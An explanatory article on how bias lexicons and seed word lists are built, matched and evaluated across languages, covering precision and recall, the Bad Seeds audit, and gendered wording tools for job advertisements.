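# Lexicon-based detection of biased language: how term lists are built, sized and kept current across languages

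## What a bias lexicon is and how matching works

A bias lexicon is a stored list of words and phrases that software matches against text to find or count language that demeans, stereotypes or leaves out people because of their gender, race or religion. Some lexicons contain only the terms, while others label each entry with the group it targets, how offensive it is and which of its meanings is offensive. Moderators use them to check social media posts, employers to check job advertisements, museums to check old catalogue entries, and developers of language models to check training text. In *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science*, Srba, Lenzini and colleagues (2021) describe the method as compiling a list, mostly by hand, and then searching a text for its entries.

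Choosing entries for a lexicon requires some view of what biased language is. *Hate Speech* (Barnes, 2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the legal scholar Robert Post thinks hate speech can be defined in four ways: by the harm it does, the ideas it conveys, its connection to principles of dignity, or the kinds of words it uses. A lexicon matches only words, but many definitions in use are broader. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) bases its detection system for English, French and Greek on the United Nations definition, which covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. This includes both insults and hostile sentences made entirely of ordinary words.

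The same mismatch appears in research on news. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) sets out 24 definitions of media bias. One concerns demeaning or "othering" labels, such as "tree-huggers" for environmental activists, which a list can easily include. Another example contrasts a senator who "attacked" a proposal with one who "questioned" it. A list that flagged every "attacked" would also flag unbiased uses of the word.

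### Three kinds of entry

These lists contain three kinds of terms. A derogatory term demeans a group in at least one of its meanings. An identity term names a group without judging it. An association term is harmless alone but becomes evidence of a stereotype when it occurs with an identity term.

| | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory term | karen | Oriental (of a person) | papist |
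| Identity term | woman | Asian | Muslim |
| Association term | submissive (with "woman") | high IQ (with "Asian") | peaceful (with "Buddhist") |

Two of the association terms are compliments but still express stereotypes. "Chairman" fits none of the rows well. A list for inclusive wording will include it because the word leaves women out, even though it insults nobody.

A match means something different in each row. A match on a derogatory term marks only a candidate harm. "Papist" may come from a history of the Reformation, a speaker may be quoting an insult to object to it, and members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves in a neutral or friendly sense, which linguists call reclamation. A match on an identity term shows only that the sentence mentions a group. A match on an association term is meaningful only when its partner is also present.

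*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) strictly excludes association words from its lists of identity terms for each group. The list for women can't include "nurse", for example, and the list for Buddhists can't include "peaceful", because such words would build the stereotype into the measurement. When an identity term matches, the software marks the sentence as relevant, and a language model then checks it for a stereotype.

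A post can contain a listed term, and even resemble a stereotype, without expressing one. For their Reddit study, *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) compiled a race lexicon of identity terms, slurs and coded language and used it only to retrieve candidate posts. They then kept the posts whose wording was close to sample sentences expressing known stereotypes. Of the 25,549 posts that passed both filters, a language model labelled 3,600 (14.1%) as stereotypes.

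Systems that blur this distinction remove much harmless text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use to clean training text, two of them word lists, and three guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Most of these systems flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure does not apply to web text in general, but it suggests that flagged text is not necessarily harmful.

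### From text to match

This example uses a list of four entries ("ass", "chairman", "snowflake" and "generation snowflake") and two sentences: "The snowflakes upstairs want my assistant to stop saying chairman" and "Snowflakes settled on my assistant's coat."

The program first splits each sentence into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, and converts everything to lower case, which removes the difference between the name Karen and the insult "karen". In some languages, spaces are a poor guide to where words begin and end. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a translation project that produced lists for 200 languages, names Assamese, Burmese, Oriya, Korean and Chinese. For these it uses a tool that cuts both the text and the list entries into short recurring pieces and compares those. Matching can also fail when the text and the list use different scripts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation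 Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested a keyword list written in the native script on Hindi typed in Latin letters, as many people type it, and none of the entries matched.

Matching also has to account for word boundaries, because a search for the bare letters "ass" would find them in "assistant", "class" and "passage". The usual remedy is to count an entry as present only when it stands as a separate unit between spaces or punctuation, a rule that *Nollywood* (2024) states for one widely used detector. This rule misses "snowflake" in a hashtag such as "#snowflakegeneration".

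Whole-word comparison would also miss "snowflakes", because the list has only the singular. So the program reduces each word to its lemma, or dictionary form, turning "snowflakes" into "snowflake" and "women" into "woman". English words have few forms, but a Greek noun changes with case and number, so a list without lemmas would need to include every form. The quality of the lemmatizer, the software that does this, therefore affects what a list can find, and Liartis and colleagues added a second one for Greek because it handled Greek terms better. When two entries share a lemma, as the masculine and feminine forms of a French noun may, their system picks the entry that differs from the word in the text by the fewest single-letter changes. Spelling variants and missing derived forms are still a weak point of string matching, as *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022)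 acknowledges.

To find multiword entries, the program tests each single word, each pair of neighbouring words and each run of three, which covers most entries. If a text contains "generation snowflake", both that entry and plain "snowflake" match. The program should keep only the longer match, because its meaning is more specific and the same words should be counted once.

At this point both example sentences have a match on "snowflake", although one of them is about the weather. Many everyday words, including "snowflake" and "karen", have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, as Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) note in *HALTT*. A last step, word sense disambiguation, uses the context to determine which sense applies. Liartis and colleagues give a language model the text and a description of the term's meanings, ask whether the use is derogatory, and instruct it to watch for quotation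 and reclamation. Many list-based tools omit this step, so they flag harmless uses as well.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased. Recall is the share of biased texts that the list flags. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences, 50 of them biased, and a list flags 40, of which 25 are biased. Precision is 25/40, or 62.5%, and recall is 25/50, or 50%. The list has raised 15 false alarms and missed 25 biased sentences. Accuracy reveals little of this, because the list classifies 960 of the 1,000 sentences correctly and a program that flagged nothing would classify 950 correctly.

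Suppose we now add "snowflake" to the list, and it occurs in 20 sentences that the list had not flagged, 5 of them insults and 15 about snow. The list now flags 60 sentences, of which 30 are biased. Recall rises to 60% and precision drops to 50%. An added entry lowers precision whenever the share of biased sentences among its new matches (here 5 in 20) is below the list's existing precision, which is nearly always true of an ambiguous word with a common everyday sense. Researchers often combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here F1 falls from 0.56 to 0.55, so the new word doesn't improve the list by that measure.

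| | Flagged | Biased among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, 50 biased in 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 62.5% | 50% |
| With "snowflake" added | 60 | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Original list, 50 biased in 10,000 | about 182 | 25 | about 14% | 50% |

In the last row, the list and its false-alarm rate are unchanged, but precision falls sharply because biased sentences are ten times rarer. Test sets often contain hateful and harmless texts in roughly equal numbers, so precision measured on them will overstate the precision of any list later run on a newspaper archive.

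Sabadin and colleagues measured the trade-off between misses and false flags on a real list. Two of the three work for an online safety company, though they tested only openly available systems. Their English test cases were hateful statements without slurs or profanity and harmless sentences written to look like hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. With very common words such as "people" removed, the list missed 60.7% of the hateful statements and flagged 52.7% of the harmless ones. With those words left in, misses fell to 45.7% and false flags rose to 70.2%. The harmless cases were unusually hard, so ordinary text would produce fewer false flags, but both rates moved in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

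Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the task. A platform that deletes posts automatically needs precision, while a researcher collecting candidates for people to read can tolerate many false alarms and will care more about recall.

### Why lists remain in use

Large language models and classifiers trained on labelled examples take account of the whole sentence, and both usually outperform a word list. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà et al., 2024) compared a word list with a trained classifier on transcribed speech in 30 languages. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.38, twice the list's 0.19. The list found more than 80% of the profanity but did poorly on hate speech and threats.

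The oldest argument for still using lists is transparency. When a list flags a sentence, anyone can see which entry matched, dispute it and have it removed. Srba and colleagues point out that this matters most where a flag may lead to punishment, as it can in European countries that treat hate speech as a crime. A list that people can inspect may still be bad, but people who could not retrain a model can correct its faults.

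Matching text against a list also costs much less than running a language model. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of posts about suicide risk, reports costs per 1,000 posts of $1.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $7.13 for Claude Fable 5. At ten million posts a day, that comes to between $10,500 and $71,300 daily, while string matching costs almost nothing. It is often practical to use both, with a list selecting candidates and a model processing only those. This lowers recall, because biased texts that the list misses never reach the model.

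Language coverage is now a weaker argument for using lists instead of classifiers. *Nollywood* argued in 2024 that lists, unlike classifiers, extend easily to hundreds of languages, but by 2025 there were guardrail models with reported coverage of 119 languages. Reported coverage overstates how well these models work across languages, though. When Sabadin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of one such model, it missed 63.4% of hateful statements without slurs in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi, compared with 8.6% in English. Their keyword list missed all such statements in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

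Lists do seem to help models with rare or local words. *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes a Hindi text in which language models recognised the word for "dog" as an insult but missed other expressions that a Hindi speaker finds very offensive. In English, Liartis and colleagues obtained a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.76 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone. Adding their list raised recall to 0.89 and left precision almost unchanged at 0.92. Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and a newer model may already recognise more of the listed words, so the gain could well be smaller today.

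A term list is still not safe to use by itself in a language with few other resources. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages, notes documented cases in the Global South where matching keywords out of context led to censorship, while harmful posts in the same regions went unmoderated.

### Bias without a listed word

The English list that Liartis and colleagues used had a recall of only 0.29 by itself, and a precision of 0.94 after the check of meaning. Nearly all the texts it flagged were hateful, but it missed about seven hateful texts in ten because most of those contained no derogatory term from the list.

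Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword list on hateful statements chosen for having no slur, profanity or explicit insult. The share it missed ranged from 54% in Mandarin to 100% in Arabic and romanised Hindi. It caught the others largely by matching identity terms such as "gay" and "black", which also triggered its false alarms, so even its correct matches had little to do with recognising hate.

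A longer list is of limited use against stereotypes that span more than one sentence. Görge and colleagues give the example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers." The identity term is in one sentence and the judgement in the other, so a program that checks each sentence separately cannot connect them. Adding "bad drivers" to the list would also flag road safety articles that use the phrase.

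## Where bias researchers took their word lists: an audit of 178 seed sets

If a list can't hold every biased expression, much depends on which words its makers choose and where they find them. The fullest evidence on this concerns seed sets, short lists of words that stand for a group or concept in a bias measurement. To measure whether book reviews portray women negatively, for example, a researcher might enter "woman, girl, she, mother" for women and "filth, poison, disaster" for negativity. The software then calculates how closely the two sets are associated in the reviews. Because seeds define what the software measures rather than flag texts, a badly chosen word shifts the result without raising a false alarm that someone might notice.

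In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and traced where the words came from. This was difficult because some researchers had left their seeds in program code, some projects gave contradictory versions in different places, and the full list for one paper never turned up.

### Seven sources and their risks

Antoniak and Mimno sorted the origins they could establish into seven types. The counts add up to more than 18 because one paper may use more than one type.

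| Source | Papers | What researchers do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-derived | 7 | Extract frequent names or identity terms from the texts under study | Unintended words slip in unless someone cleans the list |
| Re-used | 7 | Copy seeds from earlier bias research | Words may be rarer, or mean something else, in the new texts |
| Social sciences | 6 | Borrow word lists from psychological tests | A respected origin takes the place of checking |
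| Curated | 5 | Choose words by hand, often after reading the texts | The list carries the researchers' own biases |
| Lexical resources | 3 | Adapt dictionaries or lists of positive and negative words | Validation in one domain may not hold in another |
| Crowd-sourced | 2 | Ask paid online workers to suggest or rate words | Popular stereotypes become part of the list |
| Population data | 2 | Take names and occupations from government statistics | The data are mostly American and reduce groups to names or jobs |

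Some of the errors are easy to see in the lists themselves. Empath, a 2016 text-analysis tool whose lists were checked by crowd workers, has "fat" and "wrinkled" under ugliness and "mom" under domestic work. Using the domestic work list to test whether a text ties women to housework is partly circular, since "mom" already refers to a woman. A widely used "unpleasant" set from psychology includes "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", but a biography may mention a woman's divorce without disparaging her.

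### The same question with different seeds

To find out how much such choices matter, Antoniak and Mimno trained word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 100, that the software learns from neighbouring words, so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. "Snowflake" would be near "frost" in an embedding trained on weather reports, but perhaps near "millennial" in one trained on political arguments. The researchers used 8,888 *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, 28,472 Wikipedia articles, and Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romances and 136,000 of history and biography. For each collection they trained 20 models on resampled versions of the text, to see how much results varied by chance.

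In one test, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar comparing how negatively women are portrayed in romance reviews and in history and biography reviews. They calculated the cosine similarity between "female" seeds and the average of the "unpleasant" words, using six "female" sets from published papers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The six sets gave similar results for romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography. The scholar would see no significant difference between the genres with some sets and a large difference with others. A much bigger model that Google had trained on news showed similar variation, so small collections are not the only cause.

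Some of the spread is unsurprising because the six sets represent different things. One contains general words such as "woman", "girl" and "she". Another has "lady, nun, heroine, actress", and a third lists jobs that people stereotypically associate with women, such as nanny and librarian. The third set was never a definition of "female", but researchers can copy any of the three.

The order of the words can matter too, because one common method uses pairs, such as she–he and woman–man. It subtracts one word's numbers from the other's in each pair and looks for a direction that the differences share. In the *New York Times* text, the original pairs produced a single dominant direction, with "herself", "ms" and "her" at one end and "his", "himself", "baseball" and "syndergaard" at the other. The articles came from the baseball season, and Syndergaard was a New York pitcher. When Antoniak and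 Mimno shuffled the same words into pairs such as herself–man, no single direction dominated. For words about wealth and poverty, however, shuffled pairs gave a direction that accounted for more of the variation than the intended pairs did.

### Two lists of surnames

The clearest failure is a pair of lists that a 2018 study made from census data, one of 20 Black surnames and one of 20 White surnames. The lists share 19 names, including Harris, Robinson and Johnson, and differ only in that the first has Howard and the second has Nelson.

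Antoniak and Mimno scored pairs of sets on a measure they call coherence. The software subtracts the average of one set from the average of the other to get a direction, ranks the whole vocabulary along it, and compares the average ranks of the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets lie at opposite ends of the ranking, and a score near 0 means they are mixed together. On the Wikipedia text, words for career and family scored 0.933, one pair of female and male sets scored 0.909, and the surnames scored 0.050.

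Simple arithmetic explains this figure. The 19 shared names contribute equally to both averages and cancel out:

average(Black list) − average(White list) = (Howard − Nelson) / 20

The supposed direction of race is therefore just the direction from "nelson" to "howard". Even if those two names were at opposite ends of the vocabulary, the average ranks of the lists could differ by only about a twentieth of the vocabulary's length, so the highest possible score for such lists is roughly 0.05. The 2018 study noted that census data do not separate some racial groups by surname, but someone who copies the lists without the surrounding text will miss that warning.

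Less extreme overlap also causes problems. Antoniak and Mimno generated many artificial sets, each made up of a random word and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar two sets were, the less variation their shared direction explained (correlation −0.67).

They ended with advice that takes little effort to follow. Researchers should trace where their seeds come from, compare them with alternative sets, and publish every list in full with the reasons for choosing it.

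### What the reproduction confirmed

A group at the University of Amsterdam, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's study. Antoniak and Mimno had released their seed sets but not their code, although their paper asks others for better documentation. The Amsterdam group rewrote the code from the published description and a long email exchange with Antoniak.

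Van der Togt and colleagues reproduced most of the findings. They rechecked all 18 papers and confirmed the table of sources. The "female" sets again gave inconsistent results. Shuffling the gender pairs again produced a direction that did not separate female words from male ones, and "mother" and "boyfriend" fell at the same end. The two surname lists scored 0.053, this time on the *New York Times* text.

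Two results did not match the original paper. The group counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia collection, where the paper had 546,828, and the lower count is much closer to the collection's official statistics. This hardly affects the argument, but the second mismatch matters more. Antoniak and Mimno had reported that similar seed sets explain less variation in all their collections. The group found this in the news and Wikipedia texts, but in the Goodreads reviews the trend was almost absent or slightly reversed. In all four collections, coherence did fall as similarity rose. The Goodreads result strengthens the advice to test seeds on the texts under study, because even the rules about which seeds fail may not hold for other texts.

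### Copying and checking since 2021

Researchers have continued to re-use seed lists. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) prints a list of male words that begins "countryman, fraternal, wizards". The list's first 33 entries match, in the same order, a 2018 list from Antoniak and Mimno's collection. That 2018 list and its female counterpart had a coherence of only 0.375 in the audit. The 2024 version also includes "deer", "mentleman" and "cialis", the brand name of a drug.

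*How far can bias go?* (2024) likewise takes its gendered words and 220 occupations from earlier research. It leaves out occupations with no clear match in US labour statistics, which makes the list easier to compare with the US workforce than with any other country's. In 2025, Görge and colleagues complained that existing lists were often short and contained questionable words, and set quality criteria before making their own.

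Some researchers now test more than one list. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses 21 female and 21 male words. It then repeats the analysis with two other lists, one of family roles and pronouns and one of first names only.

Antoniak and Mimno expected their results to extend to models whose representation of a word depends on its sentence, but they tested only the older kind of embedding. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested models of the newer type, which fill in a missing word, first with 94 pairs of gendered words and then with 7 common ones. Bias scores fell with the shorter list and a couple of results lost statistical significance, but the effects were small with both lists, and the paper calls its method only "slightly sensitive"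 to the words. The phrasing of the test sentences mattered more, since bias appeared with one phrasing but not with another. Seeds may thus be a smaller problem for this method than for the embeddings in the 2021 audit, though 7 ordinary pairs drawn from the same kind of vocabulary are a less demanding test than surnames or stereotyped jobs.

### Seeds in other languages

All the collections in the audit were in English. Work in other languages can't simply borrow their seeds, and some of it uses new ones. For *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, researchers chose Hindi words by hand for caste, which American census tables don't cover, and for gender, race, region and religion.

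Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, show what can go wrong when seed words are translated. They find that abstract words in English have more masculine associations than concrete ones. To test this in Dutch, they chose five seed pairs before looking at any results: man–woman, boy–girl, male–female, father–mother and brother–sister. They left out the pronoun pairs from their English set because Dutch *zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". They then ran the pronouns as well, to see what effect they would have had.

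| Dutch seeds | Correlation of masculine with concrete |
|---|---|
| The five chosen pairs | −0.268 |
| The same five plus five more family and role pairs | −0.292 |
| Five pairs including the translated pronouns | +0.217 |
| *hij–zij* (he–she) alone | +0.365 |
| *man–vrouw* (man–woman) alone | +0.239 |

A negative figure means that more masculine words are more abstract. Translating the English seeds literally would have reversed the finding for the same 23,758 words. The most "feminine" words on the *hij–zij* scale included the Dutch for "we", "they" and "their", so the scale mostly separated singular from plural.

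Even the most obvious pair, man–woman, gave the wrong sign when used alone in Dutch and Estonian. Informal Dutch uses *man* as a form of address, which pulled the masculine end towards colloquial words for fools and idlers. In Estonian, *mees* ("man") forms the second half of many job titles, which are concrete because they name people. Estonian also has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so English pronoun seeds have no equivalent there. Pronoun seeds did work in Chinese, which distinguishes "he" from "she" in writing.

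Guilbeault and Desikan guarded against such accidents by averaging several pairs and reading the words at each end of the scale. They also checked 27 other Dutch pairs, such as king–queen, and all were in the right order. These steps are close to what the audit recommended, and a speaker of the language could do most of them in an afternoon.

### Keywords that count a mention as bias

By contrast, *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions of each kind of bias from earlier research but gives no source for the words in its keyword lists. The multilingual study looks for bias in translations by language models, using English lists for five kinds of bias. The gender list includes "nurse", "engineer" and "boss". The religion list has "temple", "church" and "prayer", and the culture list "rice", "tea" and "yoga".

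A keyword counts when it appears in the machine translation or in the human reference translation, but not in both. The program also looks for names of people, places and groups that appear only in the machine translation. If either check finds something and the two sentences are not similar enough in meaning, the program records a bias. It can therefore label a translation culturally biased for turning "rice" into "food", or racially biased for omitting a white fence. Most of the keywords are not derogatory, and many don't name a group. The rule detects that a subject has appeared or disappeared, and the cause may be a translation error, a synonym or, occasionally, prejudice.

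Human annotators reviewed 1,439 translations. The program had flagged 1,145 of them, and the annotators found bias in 313 of those, a precision of 27.3%. Recall was 100%, but this is based on only 294 unflagged translations, none of which the annotators considered biased. The precision is probably too high as well, because a language model had confirmed 74% of the flags in the sample but only 49% of those in the full results. The annotators agreed with about 35% of the confirmed flags and 5% of the others. Applying these rates to all 1,902 flags gives a precision of about 20%. The figures cover keywords and names together, so the lists may perform better or worse than the combined results.

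Even the successes are debatable. In one Russian example, the model wrote "temple" where the reference had "church". The annotators accepted this as religious bias, but it looks more like a poor word choice.

The method also affects comparisons between languages. Translations from Gujarati produced 220 flags, 183 of them cultural, compared with 46 flags from German. Sayeedi and colleagues see this as a sign that models handle under-represented cultures badly, which may be true. But differences in translation quality and subject matter could produce much of the gap without any difference in prejudice. The program flags only translations that differ enough from the reference, so weaker translations give it more to flag. Texts about Gujarat presumably also mention Diwali and saris, both on the culture list, more often than German news does.

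### A released list and a running list

By September 2026 at least one team was documenting its lexicon in the detail the audit had asked for. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents debate whether an English news text is biased. One agent matches the text against a list of loaded terms. The team wrote the terms and set their scores itself, without outside raters, and cites Antoniak and Mimno on how sensitive such measures are to the choice of words.

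Their appendix discloses that the list they released as data differs from the one the system uses. The data file has 449 distinct terms. When the program starts, it merges them with a dictionary in its own code, for a total of 793. Of these, 342 (43%) exist only in the code, where they have no category labels. The code is public, but anyone who rebuilds the system from the data files alone will get a list little more than half as long and different matches. Five years earlier, Antoniak and Mimno had complained about seeds buried in code, among other problems.

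Joshi and colleagues also tested how much their scores matter. When they removed the scores and reran the 1,173 test records that contained a listed term, the system still selected the same term as evidence in 90.7% of cases. This suggests that the exact scores are unimportant. The experiment didn't test the choice of terms, which the audit had concentrated on, and the test data are of little use for doing so because 336 of the 449 released terms appear in none of the 4,121 records.

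## Lists of gendered wording, from job advertisements to UN Women's GenderTerm

Besides words such as "chairman", which leave women out without insulting them, some lists include words that only hint at a stereotype. "Competitive" in a job advertisement refers to neither sex, but many people associate the quality with men, and a woman may conclude that the employer does too. Such words are harder to list because none of them is wrong on its own.

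### Masculine and feminine words in job advertisements

The best-known list of gendered words comes from Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011), in *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*. They drew on earlier psychology research for "agentic" words about pursuing one's own goals, "communal" words about relationships with others, and traits from published scales of masculinity and femininity. The list has 42 masculine entries, including "ambitio\*", "decisive" and "lead\*", and 40 feminine ones, including "loyal\*", "polite" and "support\*". The asterisk stands for any ending.

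Stems shorten a list but also match unintended words. "Compet\*" matches "competent" as well as "competitive", and "respon\*", a feminine entry, matches the heading "Responsibilities". "Child\*" was presumably meant for words like "childlike", but it also matches "early childhood educator", one of the jobs in the study. The printed list misspells "impulsive" as "implusive", so an exact copy of the list will miss the correctly spelled word.

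An advertisement's masculine score is the percentage of its words that match the masculine list, and the feminine score works the same way. Three masculine words in a 200-word text give a score of 1.5%. Gaucher and colleagues first scored 493 advertisements for 11 occupations from two Canadian job sites. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for male-dominated jobs such as plumber and engineer, and 0.70% for female-dominated ones such as nurse and bookkeeper. The difference is about half a word in a 200-word advertisement. In a second sample, of 3,640 student placements at the University of Waterloo, the figures were 1.12% and 0.91%. Feminine wording didn't differ significantly in either sample.

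Three experiments then tested whether readers react to the words. The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of advertisements for six jobs. In the masculine version of one, a hospital was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment", and in the feminine version it was "committed to providing top quality health care". In the first experiment, 43 students estimated that the share of women was about six percentage points lower at companies using the masculine versions. In the second, 63 women rated the appeal of the masculine versions at 4.16 out of 7 and the feminine versions at 4.50, while 33 men found the masculine versions slightly more appealing. In the third, 118 women read one advertisement for an estate agent. Those who saw the masculine version found the job less appealing and expected to fit in less well, but felt just as capable of doing it. No participant in the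 first two experiments mentioned the wording when asked what had influenced them.

The test advertisements were much more extreme than real ones, though. On average, 8.4% of the words in the masculine versions came from the masculine list, and none came from the feminine list. In real advertisements, only around 1% of the words were masculine, and there were usually some feminine words too. Reactions to the test advertisements are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to the much smaller amounts of masculine wording in real ones.

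### Four tools built on the same research

Kat Matfield soon turned the list into Gender Decoder, a free web page that checks English advertisements. The Technical University of Munich produced a German counterpart, FührMINT, with 61 agentic and 63 communal stems. In *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022) compared FührMINT with three commercial German tools that draw on the same strand of psychology, running all four on 86,132 real advertisements.

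| Tool | Rated feminine | Rated masculine | Rated neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FührMINT | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| BetterAds | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| 100W | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Stafff | 34% | 44% | 22% |

All four tools rated only 11.6% of the advertisements the same way. This is partly because their lists differ. The four lists agree on just 40 terms, and *Teamfähigkeit* (ability to work in a team) is feminine in FührMINT and 100W but masculine in BetterAds. The way the tools match words adds to the disagreement. One of FührMINT's most frequent "masculine" words is *Führerschein* (driving licence), presumably because it begins like *führen* (to lead). *Pflegefachkraft* (nursing professional) counts as both masculine and feminine because it contains the stems for "strength" and "care". The tools also use different rules to turn word counts into ratings, and 100W rates a text as masculine if it finds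 no listed words.

Nobody has a collection of correctly labelled advertisements, so Mihaljević and colleagues could not tell which tool was right. The tools did better at comparing groups of advertisements. On a separate sample, health and social care had the largest share of feminine ratings from both FührMINT and 100W, and came just behind cleaning and facility services in BetterAds. This makes the tools more credible for research on whole occupations than for telling an employer that a single advertisement is biased.

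### Whether the wording changes who applies

Studies of real applicants have mostly found smaller effects than the laboratory experiments might suggest. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, combined an observational study with a field experiment. In the observational study, they counted words from earlier lists in 296,000 US postings and had data on 487,000 job seekers, according to WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little to Attract More Women* (2023). Women's responses hardly varied with the wording. The experiment, in which 2,500 job seekers saw one of three versions of a posting, also found no effect of practical importance.

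*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity of applicant pools* (He and Kang, 2025) reports a more favourable result from replacing masculine wording with neutral rather than feminine wording. For example, "entrepreneurial spirit" became "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas". UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* gives figures from an earlier version of the work. A Canadian investment firm ran the same advertisement every month, and the proportion of women among applicants rose by 4% after the researchers rewrote it. More men applied too, mainly men with less typically masculine first names. *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025) praises the study's use of live postings, because laboratory effects do not always reappear in real settings. But the study covered only one advertisement,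 with 22 months of data before the change and 10 months after it, so other changes at the firm or in the job market could explain part of the rise.

Two larger randomised experiments changed the grammatical gender of words for people but not the stereotyped traits. *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023, revised February 2026) reports one on a Latin American job board for the technology sector. Staff edited a random half of the Spanish advertisements, changing, for example, *ingeniero* (engineer, masculine) to *ingeniera/o*. Across 2,201 advertisements, the average effect on women's share of applicants was zero. However, where few similar advertisements nearby had been edited, the share rose by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara think applicants treat the unusual form as a clue about the employer, and that this clue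 stops being informative once every employer uses the form. If so, a checking tool would work best while few employers used it.

Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, made a similar change to German job titles, from *Entwickler* (developer) to *Entwickler:in*. Over 1,898 advertisements the average effect was again null, but applications from women for business and management jobs rose by about 50%. Men did not apply less in any of the three job categories, although recruiters in a separate study had expected a drop.

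A list can also be built without psychological scales, from advertisements that openly state a preference for men or women. About 8% of online job advertisements in India do so. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, used such advertisements to learn which other words accompany each preference, then studied nearly 158,000 advertisements and 6.45 million applications. Some of the informative words concerned flexibility, hard skills and long hours. Gaucher's list has no entries for working hours, so it would miss wording that may matter more to applicants than "ambitious" does.

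### Which subtypes a list can detect

Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, divide gender bias in English into ten subtypes. They assign term lists to detect only two of these, and models trained on labelled sentences to detect the other eight, which include hostile remarks, stereotypes and metaphors. The four subtypes for which they released data illustrate the division between lists and models.

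| Subtype | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Generic "he" | A programmer must carry his laptop | Trained model |
| Generic "she" | A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest | Trained model |
| Explicit marking of sex | chairman, policeman | List |
| Gendered neologism | mantini, man-purse | List |

A list can't detect generic "he", because "he" and "his" are usually unobjectionable. "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop" contains the same key words as the example in the table, but the pronoun refers to John. Doughman and Khreich searched for sentences in which "a" and an occupation are followed by a pronoun, and retrieved 700 sentences covering 29 occupations. Nine annotators decided which were biased. Questions such as "How often does a programmer update his skills?" were an especially good source, since people who ask them rarely have a particular programmer in mind.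 The researchers then expanded the collection to several thousand sentences, partly by replacing "his" with "his/her" to turn biased examples into unbiased ones, so a model trained on the collection might learn little more than to check for a slash.

To find words that explicitly mark sex, they began with 86 terms from a guide by the UN's commission for Western Asia and extended the list with word embeddings. For each term, the software ranked the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity and kept the 100 nearest words. The nearest to "salesman" were "salesperson", "repairman", "peddler", "deliveryman" and "businessman". The method finds good new entries, but its top suggestion here, "salesperson", is the word an editor would recommend as a replacement.

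This produced 8,600 candidates, which Doughman and Khreich describe as distinct. Since 86 times 100 is exactly 8,600, the figure looks like the total before duplicates were removed. They then kept only words containing a gendered string such as "man", and an annotator checked those. The filter removes "salesperson" and "peddler" but keeps "manager" and "human", which aren't gendered, so the annotator's check is essential. If "man" is the only string used, the filter also removes "brotherhood" and "founding fathers", two of their own examples of exclusionary wording.

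The neologisms came from Urban Dictionary, where anyone can submit slang and vote on it. About 25,000 of its more than two million entries contained a gendered string, about 2,500 of those had at least 100 up-votes, and the researchers judged around 500 to be exclusionary. Up-votes may reflect how funny a definition is more than how often people use the word, so many of the 500 are probably rare in ordinary text.

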